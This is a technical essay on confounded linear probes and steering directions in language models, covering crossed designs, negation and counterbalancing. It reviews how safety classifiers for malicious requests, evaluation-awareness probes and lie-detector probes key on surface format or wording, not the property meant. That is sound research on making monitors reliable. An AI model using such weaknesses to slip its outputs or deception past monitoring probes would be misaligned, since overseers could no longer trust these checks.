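It is best to report the cells separately. If the scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 1.2, this probe has an AUC of 0.98 on the matched cells and 0.08 on the mismatched ones. Pooling all four cells in equal numbers gives 0.57, which makes a strong probe for unpleasant words look like a weak probe for complaints.

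The sentence about ten letters expresses no opinion of any meal, so a probe trained only on praise and complaints should score it near zero. The score of 2.0 counts against the probe, though a score of 0.1 hardly would.

A proper test needs many words, several sentences per cell, and a confidence interval computed by resampling the words. The words that create the mismatch must also appear no later than the position the probe reads. In "The meal was disgusting, said nobody", a probe that reads at "disgusting" is bound to fail, whatever it encodes, because "said nobody" comes after that position.

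### Alarming words in harmless requests

Studies of safety monitors can test cases where the word is present but the property is not. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on model activations to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets. However, they flagged as malicious 40 to 80% of the harmless questions with alarming words in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

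Another of their experiments suggests that the classifiers can respond to instructional style, so it would be premature to blame the word "kill". GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In three models, the classifiers still flagged 63 to 92% of the cleaned requests. That fell to between 0 and 17% when GPT-4o also changed the requests' instructional style.

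So the form of a request was often enough to trigger the classifier without any alarming word. A question about killing a Python process has both that form and an alarming word, and the 40 to 80% figure doesn't separate their effects. The missing comparison is a question about *starting* a Python process. If the classifier flags that question just as often, the word has no effect on how often it does so.

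The classifiers also did poorly when the property was present without the usual cues. Those trained on one collection of malicious requests recognised only 0 to 43% of the malicious requests in two other collections. Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harmfulness, since they labelled ordinary benign and malicious requests with at least 96.5% accuracy when asked directly. But classifiers based on simple word counts also did well on datasets of this kind. Asking the models to label the cleaned requests and the XSTest questions would better test whether the probes missed a distinction the models can make.

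### Truth probes and the word "not"

The best-known failure of this kind involves probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier probe, a small neural network that takes the activations of a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model as input. They trained it on affirmative statements about several topics and tested it on scientific facts and their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

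| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy at three late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other topics | 0.81–0.83 |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative, other topics | 0.37–0.41 |
| Negated scientific facts | Affirmative on all topics, plus 550 negated statements about companies | 0.53–0.60 |

They concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest this feature could be close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe that tracked only association and classified 82% of the affirmative statements correctly should classify about 18% of their negations correctly. The actual accuracy of 37 to 41% is worse than chance but well above 18%, so the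 probes probably also responded to something else.

The arithmetic of the crossed design applies here too. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $\pi$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their product $\tau\pi$ then gives the truth value the statement would have without the "not". If the probe's score is $a\tau + b\tau\pi$, it equals

$$(a+b)\,\tau \ \text{ for affirmative statements}, \qquad (a-b)\,\tau \ \text{ for negated ones.}$$

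Affirmative statements alone can't separate $a$ from $b$, and when $b$ is larger, the probe inverts on negations.

This also suggests why adding 550 negated statements, about 3% of the training data, helped so little. In a difference-in-means direction, a share $q$ of negated statements multiplies the unwanted component by $1-2q$, so 3% would leave about 94% of it and an equal split would remove it. This is only a rough guide, because the probes trained on that data were neural networks. Marks and Tegmark used an equal split, training on statements about cities together with their negations. Generalisation improved, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary.

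In some newer models, a probe can succeed on negations without seeing any in training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is lenient. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They attribute the failures to the weaker models rather than to the probing method.

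The choice of layer matters at least as much. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of that form. But in layers 4 to 10 its AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. By the middle layers it handled negations well.

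Poulis and colleagues also measured the shares of truth-related variation along two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that does not. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.10 at layer 7 and about 0.33 each at layer 12, and the direction that does not reverse had the larger share in later layers. Bao and colleagues probed the 8B model at layer 12 or 13, which may be why their probes succeeded on only some topics. A probe can therefore fail the crossed design at one layer and pass it a few layers later. Accuracy on the matched cells does not show this change, because it was already near perfect at layer 4.

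A model can also represent the truth of a negated statement without using it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that linear probes could read the truth of such statements with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model tested, but several models without assistant training didn't reflect it in their answers. So a model's wrong answers about negated sentences aren't enough to show that a probe fails on them because the model doesn't represent their truth.

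### The same design with format in place of the word

In studies of evaluation awareness, the format of the prompt often varies with the label, as a single word can in other datasets. Noël examined one dataset with this problem. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed prompt format with prompt purpose. Three of the four cells came from existing data: benchmark questions, first messages from real chats, and opening lines from a test of dialogue reasoning, which stood in for evaluation in a casual format. For the fourth, Devbunova had a language model rewrite real chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

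Devbunova trained one probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions against casual chats, and another on all four cells. These are the percentages of prompts that each classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training data | Evaluation, benchmark format | Evaluation, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matched cells | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
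| All four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

With format in the place of the word, the two contrasts for the standard probe are

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(98.8-0)+(94.5-0)\big] \approx 97, \qquad P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(98.8-94.5)+(0-0)\big] \approx 2$$

percentage points. For the probe trained on all four cells, they are about 3 and 96. The standard probe was a nearly pure format detector, although it was almost perfect on the contrast it was trained for.

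Devbunova ruled out some other explanations. The benchmark questions were originally more than twice as long as the chat messages, so Devbunova sampled chats of matching length. Rewriting chats in an academic tone without changing their structure left the share classified as evaluation at about zero. The rewriting model also mistakenly added an answer to some of the questions, which hid part of the effect. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation.

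The second probe's success is harder to interpret. All the real-use prompts came from one collection of chats and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets, so the probe may have learned to recognise the chats by their topics or phrasing. A crossed design removes only the confound that it crosses, and the test could not detect this one because its prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Holding out a whole source would test for it, much as a lexical split holds out words.

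### True and false answers under one persona

For probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions, the crossed design varies the instruction and the truth of the reply separately. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 15 personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered about 100 yes-or-no questions per persona, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. After filtering, 8,916 responses remained.

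In this dataset, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could get everything right from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They evaluated nine versions of existing probes, two of which are nearly the same. Zou and colleagues' original probe from *Representation Engineering* contrasts an honest instruction with an "untruthful" one, and a later version uses "dishonest" instead. These are the AUCs with separate prompts and with the shared persona prompt:

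| Model | "Dishonest" probe: separate → shared | "Untruthful" probe: separate → shared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.862 → 0.438 | 0.921 → 0.824 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.947 → 0.613 | 0.982 → 0.201 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.915 → 0.607 | 0.931 → 0.547 |

Two explanations suggested by the Llama results do not hold up: that the first probe had learned to detect instructions that resemble "dishonest", and that changing the word to "untruthful" mostly fixed this.

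Sharing the prompt changes whether the prompt predicts the label, but it also changes how likely each answer is and whether it follows the prompt. With separate prompts, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 83% of pairs, and both answers did what the prompt asked. After a persona prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one and goes against the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the two factors separately. In their compliance test, the system prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama, the "dishonest" probe had an AUC of 0.170 and the "untruthful" probe 0.069, so both usually scored the wrong but compliant answer higher. In a test where the false answer was always more likely, their AUCs were 0.399 and 0.588, respectively. Either factor could have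 lowered a probe's AUC under the persona prompt, even if the wording of its training instructions had no influence.

The gap between the two probes could have other causes. The "dishonest" probe is a logistic regression at layer 22, while the "untruthful" one is the main axis of variation among the difference vectors at layer 34. The order also reverses in Gemma 3, where the "untruthful" probe fell much further than the "dishonest" one. That should not happen if "untruthful" were simply the better word. Natarajan and colleagues found that the instruction pair has a large influence, so wording plausibly has some effect, but isolating it would require probes that use the same fitting method and layer and differ only in that word.

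Von Klinski and colleagues also ran a control in which both answers follow the assistant prompt. One of the two answers is still text the model wouldn't have given after that prompt, so if unexpected text were the whole problem, the probes should do just as badly. The "dishonest" probe scored 0.819, close to its original 0.862. But the "untruthful" probe scored only 0.602, less than under the persona prompt, even though the true answer was now both more likely and compliant with the prompt. Some of its original 0.921 therefore probably came from the difference between the prompts.

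These three comparisons use all four combinations of prompt and answer, but none compares a true answer after a persona prompt with a false answer after the assistant prompt. That contrast would be informative because a probe that tracks the prompt would rank the two answers in the opposite order from a probe that tracks truth, just as probes for the word and for the complaint would on the mismatched meal sentences.

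One could also object to the labels. A flat-earther who says the Earth is flat isn't lying, since a lie contradicts what the speaker believes. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately define a lie by what the default assistant would say, because a user receives the same false information either way. A probe for the speaker's sincerity might work correctly and still fail this test. Any crossed design has the same difficulty, since filling the mismatched cells requires deciding exactly what the property is. In training pairs, several definitions usually give the same labels.

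### What else negation and quotation change

One possible objection is that the mismatched sentences are an unfair test of the meal probe. "The meal was not disgusting at all" is longer than the training sentences, contains a word they lack and is an odd way to praise a meal. A sentence about the number of letters in a word is even odder. The probe might fail on these sentences because they are unfamiliar, not because it tracks the word.

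Negating statements can also reverse the correlation between their truth and the probability a model gives them. Marks and Tegmark measured this correlation in LLaMA-2-70B. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. For Spanish vocabulary, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that tracked how probable a text is would therefore also invert on negated statements.

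The direction of the errors is some help. Unfamiliar text alone would more naturally produce scores near the middle, or errors in both directions, than a consistent pull towards the word. Matched controls are a better answer, because they put the same oddity on both sides of the comparison. For negation, one can negate both words of the pair:

| | "disgusting" | "delicious" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
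| The meal was ... | 2.4 | −2.6 | $D_{\text{plain}} = 5.0$ |
| The meal was not ... at all. | 1.6 | −1.8 | $D_{\text{neg}} = 3.4$ |

If "not ... at all" shifts every score equally because of its length or strangeness, the shift cancels in $D_{\text{neg}}$. A probe that responds only to the adjective gives the same difference in both rows. A probe that detects complaints gives a negative $D_{\text{neg}}$, because "not delicious at all" is a complaint and "not disgusting at all" isn't. Here the difference shrinks but keeps its sign, so the adjective still affects the score more than whether the text is a complaint. Even a perfect probe needn't give two differences of equal size, since "not disgusting" is weaker praise than "delicious".

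These four sentences also lower the copy ceiling from 100% to 75%. A linear probe that can read only separate copies of the adjective and of "not" gives $D_{\text{neg}}$ the same value as $D_{\text{plain}}$, so it can classify at most three of the four sentences correctly.

Other controls keep "not" but change its function. "The meal was not just disgusting but cold" contains both "not" and "disgusting" and is still a complaint. If the probe scores it like "not disgusting at all", the score doesn't reflect the sentence's judgment of the meal. To test quotation, "The word 'delicious' has nine letters" can be paired with a matching sentence about "disgusting". Neither sentence judges a meal, so any difference between their scores comes from the words. "I can sum it up in one word: 'disgusting'" also puts the word in quotation marks, but it is still a complaint.

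Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, avoid inserting "not" by putting each statement in a frame that calls it either "correct" or "incorrect", so the two versions have the same structure. "Four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children, whereas calling the original sentence incorrect leaves open what is wrong with it. But changing "correct" to "incorrect" is also a one-word edit that adds a negating prefix, so, as with any other such edit, both versions need to be tested with true and false statements.

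They also measured how far a probe's output moves when it shouldn't. In their experiments a premise comes before the statement that the probe judges. Let $p(h)$ be the probability the probe gives to the statement alone, $p(h; q)$ the probability after a relevant premise, and $p(h; q')$ the probability after an unrelated one. Their error score is

$$\frac{|p(h; q') - p(h)|}{|p(h; q) - p(h)|}$$

This measure is 0 if unrelated premises have no effect and 1 if they change the output as much as relevant ones do. A second version uses premises made of random characters. Schouten and colleagues found that context which should make no difference often affected the probes. For the meal probe, one could compare how much the score changes when "not" reverses the verdict with how much it changes when a "not" elsewhere leaves the verdict unchanged, as in "We had not booked, and the meal was disgusting."

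No control covers every side effect, so it helps to separate the word from the property in several unrelated ways. Besides negating or quoting the word, a writer can use it to report someone else's mistaken opinion ("My brother expected it to be disgusting, but he was wrong") or to describe something that didn't happen ("Had it been disgusting, I would have sent it back"). These constructions differ in length, grammar and probability. If a probe classifies all of them as complaints and gives low scores to their counterparts with "delicious", the adjective explains the result much better than any peculiarity of "not".

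## Building pairs and directions that carry less of the word

If a probe still tracks the edited word in texts where the word and the property don't occur together, its builder can change the training texts, the method for computing the direction, or both. Using more word pairs or a later token position helps, but neither removes the meaning that the edited words share.

### What a shared template gains

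Many directions come from two unrelated datasets, one with the property and one without. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of using a shared template instead. They studied why models decline to answer questions, which may be ambiguous, harmful or about something the model doesn't know. A language model made a template from each question by turning one part into a slot, then filled the slot with a phrase of the opposite kind. For example, a request for a tutorial on picking a lock became one on drafting a meal plan, and *Pride and Prejudice* was replaced by an invented novel.

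Adding or subtracting the resulting directions in Qwen3-4B changed how often the model declined. Directions from 64 template pairs had a consistently larger effect than directions from separately sourced datasets. However, the test questions were built the same way as the template pairs, which may favour the template directions.

The slot also remains confounded with the property because, as Itai and colleagues acknowledge, the slot phrase itself carries the factor for harmful and unknown topics. Picking a lock sounds harmful in any sentence, so these pairs can't separate a harmful request from a mention of something harmful. Still, one of their examples suggests that the directions contain more than the slot's words. After they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model confidently named an invented actress for a film character it had previously failed to recognise. Lock-picking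 has little to do with film casts, so the direction probably includes something about declining to answer.

### Putting every word on both sides

Counterbalancing means that each word appears equally often in texts with and without the property. Contrastive activation addition, a steering method that Panickssery and colleagues published in 2024, does this with answer letters. Each training question has two answers, A and B, one of which shows the target behaviour, such as flattering the user. The builder appends each letter in turn and subtracts one activation from the other, so the letter is the edited word. If the flattering answer were always A, the direction might encode only "A minus B", so the flattering answer should be A in half the questions and B in the other half.

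Suppose the first coordinate of an activation reflects the behaviour and the second reflects the letter, which makes three times as much difference. One question of each kind gives

$$d_1 = (2,\,6), \qquad d_2 = (2,\,-6), \qquad \bar d = (2,\,0)$$

Each difference vector mostly encodes the answer letter and has a cosine of only 0.32 with the behaviour, but the letter cancels out in the average if the flattering answer is A in exactly half the questions. If it is A in a share $q$ of them, the letter coordinate of the average is $6(2q-1)$. With 60 of 100 questions, this coordinate is 1.2 and the average's cosine with the behaviour falls to 0.86. Flipping a coin for each of 100 questions typically leaves a letter coordinate of about 0.6, so it is better to balance the letters exactly.

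Counterbalancing makes a common diagnostic, how closely the difference vectors agree with their average, harder to interpret. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* applies this steering method to 36 datasets of two-choice questions and finds that it works more reliably when this agreement is higher. But when the letters are balanced, low agreement may only mean that the letter has a large effect compared with the behaviour. In the example above, the agreement is 0.32 even though the average is exactly right.

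Exact balance doesn't guarantee that a probe's scores don't depend on the letter either. Suppose the behaviour and letter directions have a cosine of 0.2 instead of being at right angles. The average still equals the behaviour's own vector, but swapping B for A moves the score along that vector by $6 \times 0.2 = 1.2$, compared with 2 for the behaviour itself. The thesis cites earlier findings, including Tan and colleagues (2024), that steering often has little effect on particular prompts, or even the opposite effect. Leftover letter bias of this kind could be one reason.

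The same idea works for the meal sentences if negation reverses the verdict in half of them:

| Praise | Complaint |
|---|---|
| The meal was delicious. | The meal was disgusting. |
| The meal was not disgusting at all. | The meal was not delicious at all. |

Each adjective now appears once in each column, and so does "not ... at all". If the activation held only separate copies of the adjective and the negation, the two columns would have the same average and $\delta$ would be zero. Any nonzero $\delta$ must therefore come from how the model combines them. The signal is weaker, however, because a model may not combine the two words until the middle layers and "not disgusting" is only mildly positive. More sentences are therefore needed to distinguish the direction from noise.

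An easier version uses instructions. "Pretend you are an honest person, not a deceptive one" and "Pretend you are a deceptive person, not an honest one" contain the same words, including the articles. But the order differs, and the activation depends on a word's role as well as its identity, so the direction could encode which of the two words comes first. Writing half of the instructions the other way round ("not a deceptive person but an honest one") balances the order too.

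### Subtracting each word's average

When the texts already exist, the builder can instead subtract from each activation the average for the word it contains. The best-known case is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find out, without any labels, whether a model represents a statement as true. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, describe how it works. Each statement appears twice, as in "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No." A linear probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

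$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to zero.

"Yes" and "No" form a word pair, and a probe could reduce this loss to zero by giving every "Yes" a probability of 1 and every "No" a probability of 0, whatever the statement. To prevent this, the method first subtracts each word's own average over all $n$ statements:

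$$\tilde h(x_i^{\text{Yes}}) = h(x_i^{\text{Yes}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h(x_j^{\text{Yes}})$$

and likewise for "No". The two groups then have the same average, so no linear probe can separate them by the word alone. Truth survives the subtraction because "Yes" follows true statements as well as false ones.

In ordinary one-word edit pairs, subtracting each word's average also removes the property. Every sentence with "delicious" praises the meal, so the average for "delicious" includes the praise. After the subtraction, both groups average zero, and so does $\delta$.

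Intermediate cases are common in natural text. Suppose that a share $q$ of the texts with "delicious" are praise, the same share of the texts with "disgusting" are complaints, and both words are equally frequent. If word and property contribute additively, subtraction removes the word's contribution completely. A praising text keeps $1-q$ of the property's contribution if it contains "delicious" and $q$ if it contains "disgusting". The average is $2q(1-q)$ over all praising texts and $-2q(1-q)$ over all complaints, so the difference between the groups is $4q(1-q)$ times the original.

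| Texts in which the word matches the property | Property difference that remains | Texts needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1× |
| 70% | 84% | 1.2× |
| 90% | 36% | 2.8× |
| 99% | 4% | 25× |
| 100% | 0% | no number is enough |

Subtraction is therefore practical even when the word predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. When the word is correct nearly 100% of the time, almost all the information comes from the few exceptions, and writing more exceptions may be easier than subtraction.

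The subtraction also works only for words whose averages the builder computes. Sadiekh and colleagues applied contrast-consistent search to pairs of harmful and safe statements, some of which differ by an inserted "not". Subtracting the averages for "Yes" and "No" doesn't remove the effect of "not". As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Consistency scores fell in models whose representations separated harmful from safe statements well, but not in the others. Adding just any token therefore can't explain the good scores, but the presence of "not" still could.

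### Passages that never name the property

Another option is to leave the telltale words out. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic used stories to find directions for emotions in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes the procedure:

1. Claude wrote short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. There were 100 topics, with 12 stories for each combination of emotion and topic.
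2. The prompt banned the name of the emotion and its direct synonyms. The story had to convey the feeling through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation.
3. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average for the other emotions.
4. They then removed the directions that account for half of the variation among emotionally neutral dialogues.

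Because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, the topics largely cancel in the third step.

The ban removes the emotion's name but not the words that usually go with it, such as "funeral" in a story about grief. Barenholtz tested how much information these words carry by replacing the model's activations with averaged static embeddings, which ignore word order and context. Anthropic had not released its stories, so the test used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model from the same prompt.

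| Direction in static embedding space | AUC on new topics | Correct emotion out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Made from the stories | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
| Made from the emotions' names alone | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
| Chance | 0.50 | 8% |

The embedding of the word "grief" helps identify stories about grief even when they don't contain the word. Leaving out the name therefore helps prevent a direction from encoding that specific word, but does much less to prevent it from encoding the general meaning of the stories' vocabulary. A direction built from such stories still needs to be compared with averaged static embeddings.

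The choice of contrast also matters. In a study of pain, averaged embeddings separated painful situations from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, not far below the 0.91 to 1.00 for directions from 25 language models. The embeddings were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, while the directions from all 25 models still separated the two. For a complaint probe, the equivalent contrast might be strong praise full of dramatic words.

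Barenholtz thinks scenarios that change one quantity and hardly any wording are a more promising source of evidence. These can also be one-word edits. "The soup took ninety minutes to arrive" describes a bad experience and "The soup took five minutes to arrive" a good one, but neither number is a pleasant or unpleasant word. The labels for the same two words are reversed in "The battery lasted ninety minutes" and "The battery lasted five minutes". A set with equal numbers of both kinds of pair keeps the carrier sentence constant within each pair and makes each number word appear equally often under both labels.

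Free-form stories differ in plot, length and style, so they lose the main advantage of one-word edits. They also take a lot of work to produce. Building the independent set meant discarding 493 of 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion.

The results can depend on who writes the stories. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, then built emotion directions in both models from each set. In all four combinations, the main axis of variation among the directions correlated with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, at 0.72 to 0.83 in the best layer. The second axis, which should reflect arousal (how intense an emotion is), correlated with human ratings at 0.41 to 0.45 with Gemma's stories, but only 0.17 to 0.21 with Apertus's. This held in both models,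 so the difference comes from the stories. Using several writers and holding one out for testing would show how much a direction depends on one writer's habits.

### Training cases that reverse the confound

Dataset builders sometimes know which feature a probe wrongly relies on and can add examples in which that feature suggests the wrong label. Von Klinski and colleagues did this after finding that existing lie detectors often responded to whether an answer followed instructions, or to how likely it was, rather than to whether it was true.

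Their own probe starts from true and false statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, together with negated versions. They added forced-opposite questions. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies, labeled only by whether they are correct. The wrong answer follows the instruction, and each model gave it over 99% of the combined probability of the two answers, so a probe that tracked compliance or probability would get these examples wrong.

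The probe is a logistic regression on the token that marks the end of the reply. Von Klinski and colleagues built it up from an older truth probe in steps. These are the AUCs in Llama 3.3 70B for the persona tests and for the test in which only the wrong answer has the required brackets:

| Probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, activation at their last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
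| Same statements, activation at the end-of-reply token | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Same, with the statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With forced-opposite questions added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| With chemical symbols added (full version) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on the personas came from moving to a different token. But the first three probes all scored compliant falsehoods higher than non-compliant truths, and only the forced-opposite questions changed that. The additional topic made almost no difference.

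The proportion of reversed cases matters more for difference-in-means than for logistic regression. Forced-opposite questions make up a third of the training data, so a difference-in-means direction would keep a third of the compliance component, by the same arithmetic as for negated statements. Logistic regression can work with fewer reversed cases, because a probe that relied on compliance would get every forced-opposite question wrong.

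Von Klinski and colleagues note that the perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that confound. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. These results are also reasonably good in other models. Under the shared persona prompt, the AUC was 0.900 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 in Gemma 4 31B. Fictional personas were the hardest, with an AUC of only 0.693 in Gemma 3 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter.

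This remedy's main weakness is that it works only for confounds somebody has thought of. One existing probe was trained on truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts, so the prompt couldn't predict the label. In Llama it scored about 0.90 in both persona tests, but 0.032 in the compliance test. Another, which involves asking the model whether it lied, passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confound tests almost perfectly in Gemma 4, but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other, unidentified confounds.

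### Projecting the word out

The remaining approach leaves the training texts alone and removes the word from the activations, or from the finished direction. Let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be unit vectors at right angles to one another that span the directions encoding the word. Then

$$h' = h - \sum_{k=1}^{m} (h \cdot u_k)\,u_k$$

has no component along any of them. van der Ben and colleagues use this formula with the main axes of variation among 40 neutral stories. For an edited word, one could put "delicious" and "disgusting" into sentences that judge nothing, such as sentences about spelling, and use the difference between their average activations.

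Projection removes a direction completely, but a linear probe may still recover the word from other directions that correlate with it. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, closes this gap. As EleutherAI explains, removing all linearly available information about a two-way distinction requires neutralising the difference between the two groups' means, and doing so is enough. Call that difference $\delta_w$ when the groups are texts with one word and texts with the other. Any edit of the form

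$$h' = h - \big(a \cdot (h-\mu)\big)\,\delta_w \qquad \text{with } a \cdot \delta_w = 1$$

makes the two means equal, where $\mu$ is the overall mean. Among these, the one that changes the activations least on average has

$$a = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\delta_w}{\delta_w^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta_w}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Once the means are equal, no linear predictor of the word can do better than a constant guess. Erasing a list of $K$ words can take up to $K-1$ directions, so longer lists risk removing more of everything else.

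In an experiment by Merin, a model did a two-step sum, writing an intermediate value and then the answer. Merin replaced the part of the activation that seemed to encode the intermediate value with the same part from another problem. When this part included a copy of a digit from the question, the replacement changed the value that the model wrote in 30% of pairs. Projecting out the copy reduced this to 2%, so most of the apparent effect of the computed value had come from the copied digit.

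Projection doesn't always remove everything of interest. After Merin projected the copy out, replacing Qwen2.5-7B's directions one token before it wrote the value still changed the value in 61% of pairs. But projection can remove too much. Merin also trained five small transformers on a task in which they certainly used such a value, and the version with the copy projected out detected this in only three. The 2% therefore doesn't prove that the model hadn't yet computed anything.

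After projection, a direction has a cosine of zero with the word directions by construction, so the zero isn't evidence that the direction encodes the property. Subtracting control texts can similarly lower a cosine. Barenholtz recounts that the pain direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a fear direction when the researchers subtracted controls that included frightening situations, and 0.58 when they used a neutral baseline for both directions.

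The words to remove may be in the model's output instead of its input. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that almost never recognise a contradiction. For example, when told that Alice is married to Bob, they accept that Alice is married to Alice. In Llama-3.2-1B, a steering vector made from the model's successes and failures seemed to fix this completely. But the vector mostly made the model write "contradiction", so accuracy on valid inferences fell from 99.6% to 40.4%.

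Two changes didn't help. Using the main axis of variation instead of the difference in means still reduced accuracy to 44.2%. Replacing the label words with "Yes" and "No", or with "A" and "B", produced vectors that still pointed along the new labels, as expected, because success still coincided with one label. To break the link, the builder would have to swap what the letters stand for in half of the examples. Yuan and Vlachos suggest swapping labels, balancing successes and failures by class, and projecting out the label words' unembedding directions, but test none of these. Balancing may also be difficult with a model that so rarely gets a contradiction right.

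In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) look for unwanted components without naming them in advance. They pair each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts, so that much of the token's own contribution cancels when the two are subtracted. A small sparse autoencoder then breaks the differences down into a few recurring components. To find out what each component does, they steer the model with it and have another language model describe the change. Removing components related to refusal from a direction for unsafe replies changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

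An autoencoder can split difference vectors into components if the components vary separately across the data. With a single word pair, every difference vector contains both the word and the property, so nothing in the data leads the autoencoder to separate them.

### When the word and the property always occur together

That problem isn't specific to autoencoders. Let $b$ be the difference that the word makes to the activation and $p$ the difference that the property makes. If every text with the positive word has the property and no other text does, the data contain only the sum $b + p$. Suppose it is $(2, 7)$. This could be

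$$(0,\,6) + (2,\,1) \quad\text{or}\quad (2,\,6) + (0,\,1)$$

with the word's part first each time. For any vector $v$, the parts $b+v$ and $p-v$ fit every training text exactly as well as $b$ and $p$ do. More texts of the same kind determine the sum more precisely but never the split, so no estimator can recover $p$, however sophisticated it is. Applying LEACE to the word makes this plain. The texts with the positive word are the same texts that have the property, so $\delta_w$ equals $\delta$, and erasing one erases the other.

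Labels alone constrain a probe's direction very little. EleutherAI's post proves that any weight vector with a positive inner product with $\delta$ can predict the labels better than a constant guess, given a suitable scale and offset. Half of all directions meet this condition, whatever the dimension of the space.

The same post gives a reason to use $\delta$ for steering anyway. If we know only that a linear predictor of the model's own concept does better than chance on the labels, then adding $\delta$ is sure to raise that predictor's output, while adding a vector in any other direction might lower it. This makes $\delta$ a safe choice for pushing the model towards the property, but the guarantee applies equally to a predictor of the word, so it doesn't help us interpret a high probe score.

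Separating the word's contribution from the property's requires information from outside the confounded set, such as neutral sentences. Suppose that in sentences about spelling, swapping the two words changes the activation by $(0, 3)$, half the word's true contribution of $(0, 6)$. Subtracting this change from the confounded vector $(2, 7)$ leaves $(2, 4)$, whose cosine with the true property vector $(2, 1)$ is 0.80. Projecting out the direction of the change instead leaves $(2, 0)$, with a cosine of 0.89. Projection does better here because it needs only the direction of the word's contribution, but it also removes any part of the property along that direction. If the property were $(1, 2)$, projection would leave $(1, 0)$ and the cosine would be 0.45.

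Neutral sentences help only if the word contributes in the same direction in them as in praise and complaints. Sentences in which the word and the property disagree don't require that assumption, because they show the word's effect in the kind of text the probe has to classify.
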